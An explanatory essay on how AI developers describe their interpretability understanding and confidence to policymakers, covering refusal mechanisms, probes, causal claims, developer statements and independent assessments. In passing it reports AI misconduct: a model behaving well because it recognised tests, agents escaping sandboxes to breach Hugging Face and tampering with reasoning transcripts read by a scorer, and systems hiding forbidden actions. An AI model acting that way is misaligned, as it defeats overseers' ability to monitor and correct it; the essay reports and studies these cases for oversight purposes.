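# Telling policymakers how well AI developers understand their models: confidence scales, misreadings and a shared vocabulary

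## What it means to understand a model, and what it means to be confident

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that explains a model's behaviour by the computations inside it. Its results now matter to governments, which have to judge how far to trust AI developers' published statements about what happens inside their models. Climate science faced a similar problem. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, responded with calibrated language, a fixed set of words with published meanings for degrees of certainty. Whether similar language could be used for claims about AI models depends on what developers mean by "understand" and "confident". They already use both terms freely, and each has several meanings.

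### Why developers do not know how their models work

A large language model takes in text and produces more text, a word or part of a word at a time. Its core is a neural network, a long series of simple calculations whose result depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Programmers don't choose the weights, which start out random. During training, the network predicts the next word in vast amounts of text. After each batch, an automatic procedure called gradient descent adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the predictions. A later round of training, called fine-tuning, shapes the model's behavior, for example by rewarding it for refusing dangerous requests.

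Engineers write the training procedure, and the model acquires its abilities through training. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, told VandeHei and Allen for their Axios column *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that "you're sort of growing it." *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review by 29 researchers from companies and universities, states that in almost all cases developers do not understand the mechanisms behind what their systems have learned.

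Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers with access to a network know every weight exactly, can repeat any run perfectly and can alter any number at any step. They compare this to a physicist who could see and move every particle in the universe. Even with complete access and exact measurements, it is hard to turn the arithmetic into an account a person can use. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. It had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves, where a person would add and carry. Researchers worked this out only afterwards.

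### The parts and the tools, on one refused request

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, which give off chloramine, a toxic gas, when mixed. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model that the developer Anthropic released in October 2024, declines, although it will advertise either product alone. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses this request as a case study, and we use it here to introduce the vocabulary.

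As the network processes a request, each layer produces a list of numbers called **activations**. These differ with every request, unlike the **weights**, which stay the same for every user. A **feature** is a pattern in the activations that seems to stand for something, such as a particular chemical or harmful requests in general. Many single neurons, the smallest units of the network, respond to several unrelated things, so researchers looking for features have mostly looked for directions, meaning particular mixtures of many neurons' activity.

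A **probe** is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a label from a model's activations, such as whether the model is about to refuse. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it. Sharkey and colleagues warn that a probe can succeed on activations with no causal connection to the output, and they would use probes only to generate hypotheses.

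A **sparse autoencoder** searches more broadly than a probe, which finds only what somebody thought to look for. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite the activations as a combination of a few entries from a very large dictionary. Researchers hope that each entry will match one feature. The dictionary depends on the text used to build it. According to Sharkey and colleagues, autoencoders trained on general text mostly lack a good entry for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chat transcripts have one. The rewriting also loses a good deal of information. When researchers replaced some of GPT-4's activations with versions rebuilt from a dictionary of 16 million entries, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power.

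Researchers test whether a part matters by interfering with it. **Ablation** deletes a component's activity, usually by setting it to zero, and records what the model then does. **Activation patching** replaces the activity with values from a different run. In the textbook example, a researcher runs "the capital of Italy is", copies some activations into a run of "the capital of France is", and checks whether the answer changes from Paris to Rome. For the refusal, one could copy activations from a request about bleach alone and see whether the model now writes the advertisement. Patching identifies the parts that account for the difference between two runs, but misses those that account for what the runs share, such as the fact that both answers are cities.

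A **circuit** is a set of connected components that together carry out some task. Lindsey and colleagues traced one for the bleach-and-ammonia refusal. They built a more readable stand-in for the model out of 30 million features and worked backwards from the first word of the reply, "I", since Claude's refusals tend to open with "I apologize". Across many requests, they found that features for particular dangers fed into features for harmful requests in general, which in turn led to a refusal. They suspect that the model learns the separate kinds of harm from general text and that fine-tuning then connects them. Because the stand-in is only an approximation, they also removed key features in the real model and read what it wrote. They report that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases, which are successes, capture only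 a small fraction of what the model does.

### Three things a developer may know about a refusal

A developer can establish that a model refuses dangerous requests by sending it thousands of them and counting the refusals. This is behavioural evidence, which comes from what a model does or writes, without any look at its internals. Such evidence can be very good, but it involves no claim of understanding, in the sense of a statement about how or why the behaviour comes about. The reasoning that many models write out before they answer is also behavioural evidence, because it is output, even though it seems to show the model's internal process. Sharkey and colleagues cite several studies in which the written reasoning did not fully match the process that produced the answer. The gap may be widening. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic reported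 that the company's Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. He gave this as one reason for developing "white-box" monitoring, which inspects activations directly.

A developer may also know *which internal parts affect* the refusal. What the developer can claim about them depends on the experiment. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) apply Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions to refusal. If activations at some layer predict refusals, a researcher can say that refusal can be read off that layer, but not that the layer computes it. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, the researcher can say so for the conditions tested. This doesn't show that those activations are *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold against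 new jailbreaks, the prompts people devise to get round refusals. A researcher can go further and ask which change would have made the model refuse a particular jailbroken prompt, but the answer holds only for that prompt.

The word "the" has caused trouble in research on refusal, because what first looked like a single mechanism turned out to have several parts. *Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety across languages, recounts the earlier findings. In 2024 Arditi and colleagues found a single direction in the activations that governs refusal. Deleting it makes the model answer harmful requests, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones. A year later Wollschläger and colleagues found whole families of directions with the same effect. Zhao and colleagues then separated a signal for "this is harmful" from a signal for "refuse", so a jailbroken model can still register a request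 as harmful while complying with it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal and finds distinct directions for them. Pushing the model along any of these produces much the same trade-off between refusing what it should and refusing too much, yet ablation leaves several refusal components in place. The 2024 result still holds, since deleting the direction did suppress refusals. A developer who said at the time "we have found a direction that controls refusal" was right, but one who said "we know how refusal works" had gone well beyond the evidence, and a legislator would have had a hard time hearing the difference.

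A regulator usually wants to know why the model will go on refusing in situations nobody has tried. No finite list of tests can show this, because some behaviour appears only in circumstances the testers did not foresee. Imagine two models that both decline the bleach-and-ammonia advertisement, one because it has in some sense worked out that the mixture is toxic, and the other because it reacts to the two words appearing together. They give identical answers on every test that names the chemicals, but different answers when a user names two brands of cleaner instead. Ayonrinde and Jaburi draw a matching distinction for explanations. An explanation can reproduce a model's outputs without following the steps by which the model reaches them, and they count it as faithful to the mechanism only if it follows those steps. Internal evidence helps here if it identifies the right steps, but it can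 also fail to hold on new inputs. Joshi and colleagues cite a circuit that proved brittle on different inputs, although removing it had suppressed a behaviour on the test set.

The field's definition of understanding lets either of two abilities count. Sharkey and colleagues define it as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", *or* to accomplish other practical goals. Predicting behaviour on arbitrary inputs is extremely demanding. By the practical standard, a developer who can switch refusals on and off by adjusting one direction in the model's activations already understands something about refusal, even if they can't predict whether the next jailbreak will work. Researchers have been moving towards the practical standard. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025)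 that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving particular safety problems, and Lindsey describes a similar shift at Anthropic, away from trying to fully understand a network's mechanisms. This is a reasonable way to spend research effort, but it means that people who say "we understand this" may increasingly mean "we can do something useful with this".

### Three things "confident" can mean

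Someone who says "We are confident that the model refuses dangerous requests" might be giving a *probability*, meaning that they think the statement is very likely true. They might be describing the *strength of the evidence*, meaning how much testing supports the statement and how good that testing was. Or they might be reporting *agreement* , meaning that the people who know the subject mostly think the same. In conversation these usually go together, but one can be high while another is low, as a small invented example shows.

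Two developers can report the same probability based on very different amounts of evidence. Suppose Developer A sends its model 20 dangerous requests and the model refuses all 20, while Developer B sends its model 2,000 and gets 1,910 refusals. Laplace's rule estimates the probability that a model will refuse the next request by adding one to the number of refusals and two to the number of requests, then dividing the first by the second. This assumes that every refusal rate was equally plausible before the test and that the next request comes from the same pool. The estimate is 21/22 for A and 1,911/2,002 for B, which both come to 95.5%. If each model then complied with five dangerous requests in a row, A's estimate would drop to 78%, while B's would drop only to 95.2%. A legislator who hears only "about 95%" cannot tell whether the estimate is based on 20 requests or 2,000.

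If ten specialists looked at A's results and all expected a refusal next time, their agreement would add very little, because it would rest on the same 20 requests. Specialists looking at B's much larger test might well disagree about whether its 2,000 requests resemble what a determined attacker would write. That disagreement would be worth hearing about, and neither the percentage nor the size of the test would reveal it.

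For years much of the interpretability field agreed that single neurons were too tangled to read, but the evidence for that view is now in dispute. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, note that few of today's tools work with neurons. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay he labels a working hypothesis, that he and others had misread the classic evidence. He attributes much of the apparent tangle to the design of one early image model and to weak tools. Shone and Dunlap studied what neurons contribute to the output, whereas earlier work had mostly studied what activates them. They found a neuron contributing two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. Five days after their post, inneratom-ai (2026) published a partial rebuttal,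 *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, based on tests of 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each word or word fragment but a greater number, about twenty times as many in the largest Gemma 3 model as in the smallest. The question is still open, but anyone who had polled the field a few years ago would have found broad agreement and could easily have mistaken it for strong evidence.

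The IPCC keeps these ideas apart, with one scale for probability and another that combines evidence and agreement. AI developers generally use "confidence" for both. When Lindsey and colleagues write that they ran interventions "to gain confidence" that their mechanisms were real, they are talking about evidence. In February 2026 Anthropic set itself the goal of developing an in-house method for finding jailbreaks that is as good as the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to look for them, and wrote: "We have moderate confidence that we can achieve this goal." That sounds like a probability, but Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* attaches no number to it, and the reasons that follow (a technical path that should work, research progress that is hard to predict) describe the grounds for the forecast. The company met the goal in October, ahead of schedule, but one success isn't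 enough to tell whether "moderate" meant 40% or 80%.

When a developer tells a legislator "we understand why the model refuses these requests", it can be unclear both what kind of understanding the developer is claiming and how confident it is. The claim could rest on a count of refusals, on an ablation that worked for the prompts tried, or on an explanation good enough to predict how the model will respond to requests nobody has written yet. The developer could be almost certain on thin evidence, or think the claim only probable after years of work, and people outside the company may or may not agree.

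## What developers and official reports have said about understanding models

Governments have heard different accounts of how well anyone understands AI models. In 2023 an investment firm told the US president and the UK Parliament that the problem of understanding them was solved. Two years later the head of Anthropic wrote that his own company did not understand its models, but that he would bet on a reliable way of examining them within ten years. The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have since moved away from seeking complete explanations, while the smaller company Goodfire has announced that it can understand most of the neurons in some very large models. The evidence for these statements varies widely, and few of the people making them said how sure they were in a way that anyone could check later.

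### The 2023 claim that the black box was solved

In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz made the case to the US president for protecting open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and modify. It later repeated its argument to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's inquiry into large language models. Its *written evidence on Large Language Models* addressed a common worry among people who want safety rules, that AI models are "black boxes" whose reasoning nobody can see. The firm wrote that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue", but did not name the advancements.

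Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares collected the responses in *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a companion page to their 2025 book on the dangers of advanced AI. Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's interpretability team, replied that almost any machine-learning researcher should have known the statement was false. Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, had made the same claim to US senators and admitted when pressed that it wasn't true. The signatories included Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Meta, the economist Tyler Cowen and the programmer John Carmack. Carmack said he "hadn't proofread" the text and called the line "clearly incorrect". As far as Yudkowsky and Soares know, neither the firm nor any signatory has told either government about the error.

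Two research results from the same year suggest how far off the claim was. Cammarata recalls that in 2023 Anthropic's researchers scored the neurons of a tiny, one-layer language model on how well a person could explain them. On a scale that went up to 14, the median neuron scored 0, because the rater could not come up with any hypothesis. A project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Anthropic's team got much better results with a sparse autoencoder than with neurons, but still on the one-layer model.

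Andreessen Horowitz used no word of uncertainty, so a rule about when to write "likely" or "very likely" might not have caught the mistake. A rule requiring the firm to cite its evidence next to the claim would have been more likely to catch it, because a committee clerk could then have asked a specialist whether a result in a one-layer model resolved anything.

Critics of the claim have also used loose numbers. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that interpretability is between 1/50th and 1/5,000th as far along as it needs to be to tackle the big problems in AI. They also think it has produced less than a thousandth of the understanding that IBM's engineers had of Deep Blue, the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov. The first figure spans a hundredfold range and has no stated unit. They say they did not calculate the second. A legislator could easily repeat either figure without saying how rough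 it is.

Their account of a demonstration with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, is more informative. The model would say that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. Researchers at the laboratory Transluce had used another AI to write English summaries of what makes each part of the model activate. When they asked the model which number was bigger, the summaries linked several of the strongest activations to the September 11 attacks, dates or Bible verses. In the Bible, verse 9:11 comes after 9:9. When the researchers suppressed those activations, the model gave the right answer. Yudkowsky applauded, because he had never seen anyone fix a language model's mistake by finding an influence inside it and removing it. He also noted that the same repair would have been trivial in a five-line program that a person had written.

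Official bodies were more cautious than the investors. In May 2024 the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee described the black box as perhaps the most far-reaching challenge in governing AI. It concluded that where nobody can view a model's chain of reasoning, the model's outputs must be tested more strongly. In January 2025 the first International AI Safety Report, which about a hundred experts prepared for some thirty governments, said that developers still understood little about how their models operate.

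### Forecasts and deadlines

Interpretability researchers have also made large promises to governments. When the US government asked for comments on its planned AI Action Plan in 2025, a group of them responded with *AI Action Plan RFI* (request for information). They disagreed with the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's warning that people facing superhuman AI would be like three-year-olds. As experts, they wrote, they could "report" that human understanding of superhuman AI is "both achievable and essential". They reasoned that although people can't outwit a smarter opponent, they can always open up an AI system and inspect its computations.

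They are right about the access. The idea that access will lead to understanding is a forecast, since nobody then had a broadly superhuman system to study. But "report" is a verb for findings, so an official who reads that experts can report something will probably assume they have already observed it.

In April 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told a general audience in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work". He described a future "MRI for AI" that would have a high probability of finding a wide range of problems in a model, such as a tendency to deceive or to seek power. He wrote that he would "bet strongly" on interpretability reaching this point within five to ten years. He also set Anthropic the goal that interpretability should "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

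Amodei's bet is his opinion of what will probably happen. The company's goal has a date at least three years earlier than the period he was willing to bet on, and a company can reasonably set a target that it expects to miss. A reader who remembers only "reliably detect most model problems by 2027" could easily mistake the goal for a prediction, but Amodei did not say how likely he thought the company was to meet it.

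As evidence, he wrote that Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, but he thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. On those figures, the company had found 3% at most. Its researchers had traced a small number of circuits by hand, and he expected a model to contain millions. In one exercise, a "red team" planted a flaw in a model, such as a habit of exploiting a loophole in its task, and several "blue teams" tried to work out what was wrong. More than one succeeded, and some of those made good use of interpretability tools. This is decent evidence that the tools can help people find a flaw they know exists, but much weaker evidence about how often a routine scan would find one that nobody had planted.

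In December 2026 Lindsey wrote that Anthropic's tools for turning a model's internal activity into text were becoming part of the monitors it runs on its products, but were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Whether that means the company will miss its goal depends on which problems count, what share of them is "most", and how rarely a "reliable" tool may fail. Amodei specified none of these, and "by 2027" could mean the start of the year or the end.

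Anthropic worded the jailbreak goal in its safety roadmap much better. The goal used the unquantified phrase "moderate confidence", but it also set a deadline of 1 January 2027 and a standard of comparison, which was the jailbreaks that outsiders in Anthropic's bug bounty could collectively find against the filters that guard information about chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic said in advance that it would judge the goal by writing a report comparing its own findings with theirs. It then compared its automated system with the bounties it had run on its biological weapons filters between April and September 2026. Anthropic assessed its own work, but outsiders at least know what it was supposed to have done.

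A precise goal makes up for much of the vagueness in a term like "moderate confidence", because people can check whether the goal was met. The term would become useful if Anthropic applied it to many such goals. If Anthropic had marked thirty goals "moderate confidence" and met twelve, readers would know roughly how likely a goal with that label was to be met, even if the company had never defined the term.

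Amodei did not want governments to require "MRI" scans. He thought the practice was so undeveloped that it wasn't clear what a law should require. He suggested making companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. California passed a disclosure law, SB 53, in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and to summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model. It does not specifically require them to report what they know about the model's internals.

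SB 53 forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they made them in good faith and on reasonable grounds. That might deter a developer from claiming that someone has "resolved" the black box, if the claim were tied to such a risk. It would probably do little to deter a claim like "we understand why the model refuses these requests", because the developer could say it meant "understand" in whichever sense its evidence supports.

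### Google DeepMind settles for partial understanding

By the end of 2025 some of the field's best-known researchers had lowered their expectations. Nanda told Robert Wiblin of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that the most ambitious vision of mechanistic interpretability was "probably dead". He saw no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking. On 1 December 2025 Nanda, Smith and colleagues on his team published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, addressed mainly to fellow researchers. They wrote that progress towards reverse-engineering whole networks had disappointed them, both in their own work and in other people's.

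The team gave technical reasons. The error that sparse autoencoders introduce when they rebuild a model's activations "shows no signs of going away". When a researcher disables one part of a network, other parts can take over its work, so this kind of test, called an ablation, may make an important part look unimportant. Models also increasingly act over many steps and use other software along the way, so the process to be explained is far longer than a single pass through the network. The team judged that near-complete reverse-engineering "still feel[s] far out of reach", though it couldn't rule out success with more time and investment.

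The authors attribute their achievements so far to "highly-incomplete but useful understanding". Their main example comes from Anthropic. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that goes against its developers' intentions, the rate had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Lindsey's team identified a direction in the model's activations associated with this awareness and subtracted it while the model ran. The rate then rose to roughly 8%.

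The researchers had derived that direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts. They had no detailed account of how the model detects a test or how that affects its behaviour, and the far more elaborate sparse autoencoders did no better. Their result still changed the answer to a question any regulator would ask, because a truthful report of "0% in our tests" would have led readers to the wrong conclusion.

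The 8% figure is uncertain too. Nanda and colleagues say that a core difficulty in such work is checking that a change in behaviour comes from removing the awareness rather than from a side effect of altering the activations. The subtraction also removed only part of the awareness, so the rate without any awareness might be higher. A fair statement would give both percentages and explain how the researchers got each of them. This would be more useful to an official than most claims to understand the model in general.

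The same researchers are unusually frank about having misjudged their progress. They spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and kept improving their scores for rebuilding activations, but could not say what a better score meant for their goals. When they tried practical tasks, some of their expectations proved wrong. For example, they had expected probes built on the autoencoders to cope better with unfamiliar inputs, which was largely false. They now want researchers to test their understanding on tasks with a checkable result, such as discovering a goal that colleagues have secretly trained into a model. When a developer reports that an interpretability score has improved, policymakers could ask, as these researchers came to, what the developer can now do that it couldn't do before.

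### Anthropic and Goodfire on what they can now understand

A year later Anthropic announced a similar move away from complete explanations. Lindsey's team now favours work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is the growing gap between models' written reasoning and what they do. Lindsey noted that OpenAI had reported a similar trend between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Another reason is that AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigating such a case often depends on finding out what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

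Anthropic describes how well it understands models differently from page to page. In late 2025, it wrote of models on the front page of its research site, the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, that "nobody really knows how they work internally". On its main website, it now writes that it has techniques "that allow us to understand models’ inner workings in plain language". One of these is the natural language autoencoder, which translates activations into sentences. Its inventors, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), wrote more cautiously in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that the sentences "read as plausible interpretations". Someone who read only the main website would think more highly of the method than someone who read the paper.

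The most helpful and least formal label comes from Anthropic's team, which asks readers to treat its short notes on unfinished work like a colleague's preliminary results at a lab meeting, "rather than a mature paper". One such note, in the October 2026 edition of *Circuits Updates*, described an improved tool for reading concepts from a model's middle layers (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026). The label doesn't express a probability, but readers learn from it how much checking the work has had, which is often what an outsider most needs to know and can't judge from the text.

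Goodfire's announcement seems to contradict Anthropic's. Cammarata wrote that "we can now understand most neurons in models up to trillions of parameters" (parameters are the adjustable numbers in a network). His best-known figures come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model. A neuron's activity can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and the two ends of this range may do different things, so the figures count each end separately as a "neuron pole". Roughly 90% of poles have one main function, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related functions, and about 2–4% are not yet understood.

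How many jobs a neuron has depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that responded to the letters "iy", came to respond to "diy" during training, and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". This history suggests one use that spread, although the uses can look unrelated in a list of examples. Another neuron responds to the Titanic and seemed to have other, unrelated jobs. Often it was detecting that the next word would be "boat", which the researchers' tool had missed because it looked only at the preceding text.

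He warns against relying on the percentages, because they depend on how weak an activation the researcher counts and whether the researcher treats closely related idioms in two languages as one thing or two. He doesn't think a single score matters much and had removed it from the essay, but he put it back when early readers "felt unanchored without even a rough number". He asks people to treat any overall "cleanliness" score as a rough guide, though readers were still likely to remember the 90%.

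In a companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report firmer measurements from a different open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They first switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the part of the network they were studying. The model's error in predicting text rose by only 2.9%, so that part's contribution to the predictions came mostly from a small minority of strong activations. They then had AI agents experiment on individual neurons and write a short description of each. Given only the description, another model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

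In a harder test, the researchers removed a neuron and used its description to simulate what it would have done. Where neurons fired strongly, this repaired 73% of the damage that any simulation could have repaired. These are good results for strongly firing neurons. Tigges and colleagues also say that some neurons really are polysemantic, meaning they do several unrelated things.

Goodfire's results are compatible with Anthropic's decision to stop pursuing a full account, because the two companies are talking about different things. Goodfire counts neurons whose individual jobs it can describe. Lindsey's team wants to know why a model did something, such as hiding a forbidden action, and that depends on how a great many neurons worked together on one occasion. Several percentages now in circulation could all pass for "how much of a model we understand":

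| Reported by | Figure | What it is a share of |
|---|---|---|
| Cammarata | about 90% | neuron poles in Qwen3-32B (those with one main job) |
| Tigges and colleagues | 73% | repairable damage from removing a neuron, in its strong range |
| Lindsey and colleagues (2025) | about 25% | prompts for which circuit tracing gave satisfying insight, in Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Amodei | 3% or less | concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet, if it contains a billion or more |

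A hypothetical calculation shows how researchers can score high on understanding neurons but low on understanding behaviour. Suppose a behaviour depends on 20 neurons, and researchers understand 90% of all neurons, with the ones they don't understand scattered at random. The chance that they understand all 20 is 0.9 to the power of 20, or about 12%. If they understood 97% of neurons, it would be about 54%. Real behaviours may involve far more than 20 neurons, which would lower the chance. But the gaps may fall mostly on neurons that hardly matter, in which case the calculation is too pessimistic. Even a researcher who understood all 20 neurons would still have to work out what they do together.

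The companies also studied different models. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a reply to Goodfire, praises the work but points out that nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether it applies to their models, whose designs are not public. A regulator would mostly be asking about those models. testingthewaters still thinks it reasonable to expect at least some of the work to carry over to them.

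Researchers still disagree about the future of this research programme, and neither the 90% figure nor Anthropic's change of plan settles the dispute. Cammarata thinks the prospects for understanding networks may be far better than he had feared, and that researchers can study neurons directly without first training a second network to untangle them. Nanda's and Lindsey's teams have focused on other work.

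### When outsiders can't see the evidence

A developer's statements matter less if someone independent can examine the evidence behind them. The closest examination so far looked at how fast Anthropic's research is moving, not at how its models work internally, but it ran into a problem that would affect both kinds of review. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had staff at Anthropic from August to October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews, reviewed internal data and took no payment.

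METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at around twice its earlier rate on well-specified tasks. It called this estimate highly uncertain and said it wouldn't be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. Bot Mutiny reports that METR gave separate ranges for different sources of uncertainty. On the main benchmark index, progress was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates between 1.1 and 2.9. METR also estimated that AI itself was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, but called this a guess. None of the developers' statements above about their models' internals describes its uncertainty as fully.

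Readers can't check most of the key evidence, however. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR had negotiated the right to reveal that the report was redacted and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

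This matters for any scale that combines evidence with agreement, as the IPCC's confidence scale does. The public can learn that most of the METR staff on the project shared the main judgement, but has to trust METR on whether the evidence was strong. Developers would probably also object to publishing the evidence for claims about the inside of a commercial model, since a detailed account of how the model works could help a competitor build one. METR's arrangement is a useful precedent for such cases because readers know how much of the conclusion rests on the secret evidence.

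The assessment also revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private statements. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions of the company's August 2026 risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

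A shared vocabulary could have helped here. Anthropic's staff had already made an estimate, formed a view about which way it might be wrong, and acknowledged that the true value could be on the other side of the line. The public sentence included only which side the estimate fell on. "Probably a little under 2, though quite possibly more" would have been nearly as short and disclosed no trade secrets. The omission had some importance. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

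In other cases there may be no internal evidence to redact. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running on a cybersecurity test escaped from their sealed environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. In *Unread, Not Unreadable* (2026), the blogger James Henry searched the resulting reports and found that the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" appear nowhere in METR's 91 pages or OpenAI's 51. Neither organisation reported looking inside the model, though someone may have done so.

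The investigators relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts in which the agents had written out their reasoning. The agents believed that an automatic scorer would read these transcripts, and had researched how to fake, edit or delete them. METR found small-scale tampering in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and could not rule out that it had missed more skilful attempts. OpenAI nonetheless stated without qualification that its current system for monitoring written reasoning "would have caught the initial relevant activity" more than a day before the breach, had it been running. Claims about what would have happened are hard to support, but OpenAI could test this one by running the monitor over the saved transcripts. The test would be fair as long as the agents had not altered the relevant passages.

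Henry accepts that investigators had few good tools for reading the internals of agents at work, and cites the DeepMind team's remark that most techniques work poorly on this sort of behaviour. Better tools may not help with this incident, because METR could not run the main model involved, and OpenAI told METR that the company's own researchers couldn't either.

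## How often research papers claim more than their methods show

Developers' public claims about the inside of their models are usually based on research papers, so overstatement may start there. In a pilot study of 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of each claim with the experiment behind it. About half of the claims could be read as saying more than the experiment supported. That figure depends heavily on how one scores a few common words, such as "encodes".

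### What a probe, an intervention and a counterfactual can show

The study measures claims against the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder. Pearl names its three levels association, intervention and counterfactual in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018). Association means observing which things occur together, and intervention means doing something and observing the result. Counterfactual questions ask how a particular case would have turned out if something had been different. Answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one.

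Suppose a model refuses 40 out of 100 test prompts. A researcher trains a probe on the activations at one layer, and it gives a high reading for 40 prompts, of which the model refuses 36. The model therefore refuses 90% of the prompts with a high reading, against 40% of all prompts, so a high reading is associated with refusal. Joshi and colleagues would call refusal *decodable* from this layer, which is a weaker claim than saying that the model represents refusal there. An earlier layer might detect something else, such as the names of dangerous chemicals, and pass that information both to the layer under study and, by another route, to the parts of the model that produce the refusal.

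To find out whether the layer affects refusal, the researcher can overwrite its activations and let the rest of the network run as usual. Pearl writes this intervention as "do", so the researcher estimates p(refusal | do(high reading)) instead of p(refusal | high reading). If the chemical names alone caused both the high readings and the refusals, forcing a high reading on all 100 prompts would leave the number of refusals at 40. If refusals rose to 70, the layer's activations must affect refusal, at least on these prompts.

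Such a result shows that the change is *sufficient* to shift the behaviour on average, but not that the activations are *necessary* for refusal, because other parts of the network may also be able to produce refusals. Joshi and colleagues use the term "control handle" for a direction that pushes a model towards refusing. Such a direction may mix several concepts, or work by a shortcut that the model doesn't normally use.

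A counterfactual question is about one run that has already happened, such as what would have made the model refuse a particular jailbroken prompt. Researchers can't answer it from an average. If refusals rise from 40 to 70, the intervention may have turned 30 compliant answers into refusals, or it may have turned 45 into refusals and 15 refusals into compliant answers. In Pearl's method, the researcher works out the background conditions of the original run, changes one thing, and then calculates the outcome with those conditions held fixed. According to Joshi and colleagues, activation patching carries out only the second of these three steps.

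This is the most debatable part of their scheme. A researcher can rerun a network on the same prompt with one set of numbers altered, whereas a doctor can't give and withhold a drug from the same patient at the same moment. For a claim about those numbers, the rerun looks very much like an answer to the counterfactual question. The question is harder to answer when the claim is about a concept such as harmfulness, because someone has to decide what else would have changed along with it. Joshi and colleagues themselves list it as an open question when patching amounts to a true counterfactual.

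### How the pilot study scored claims

The 50 papers date from 2021 to 2026 and come from major machine-learning and language-processing conferences, their workshops and preprints. The researchers chose them to cover the main methods in the field, so they are not a random sample. The researchers have not published the list and name only two of the papers, both as examples of careful wording.

Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 did the first round of annotation, with people overseeing it. It read each paper, copied out 186 claims, and gave each claim two ratings on the causal ladder, one for what the method can establish and one for what the wording asserts. A codebook told it which words and methods belong at which level:

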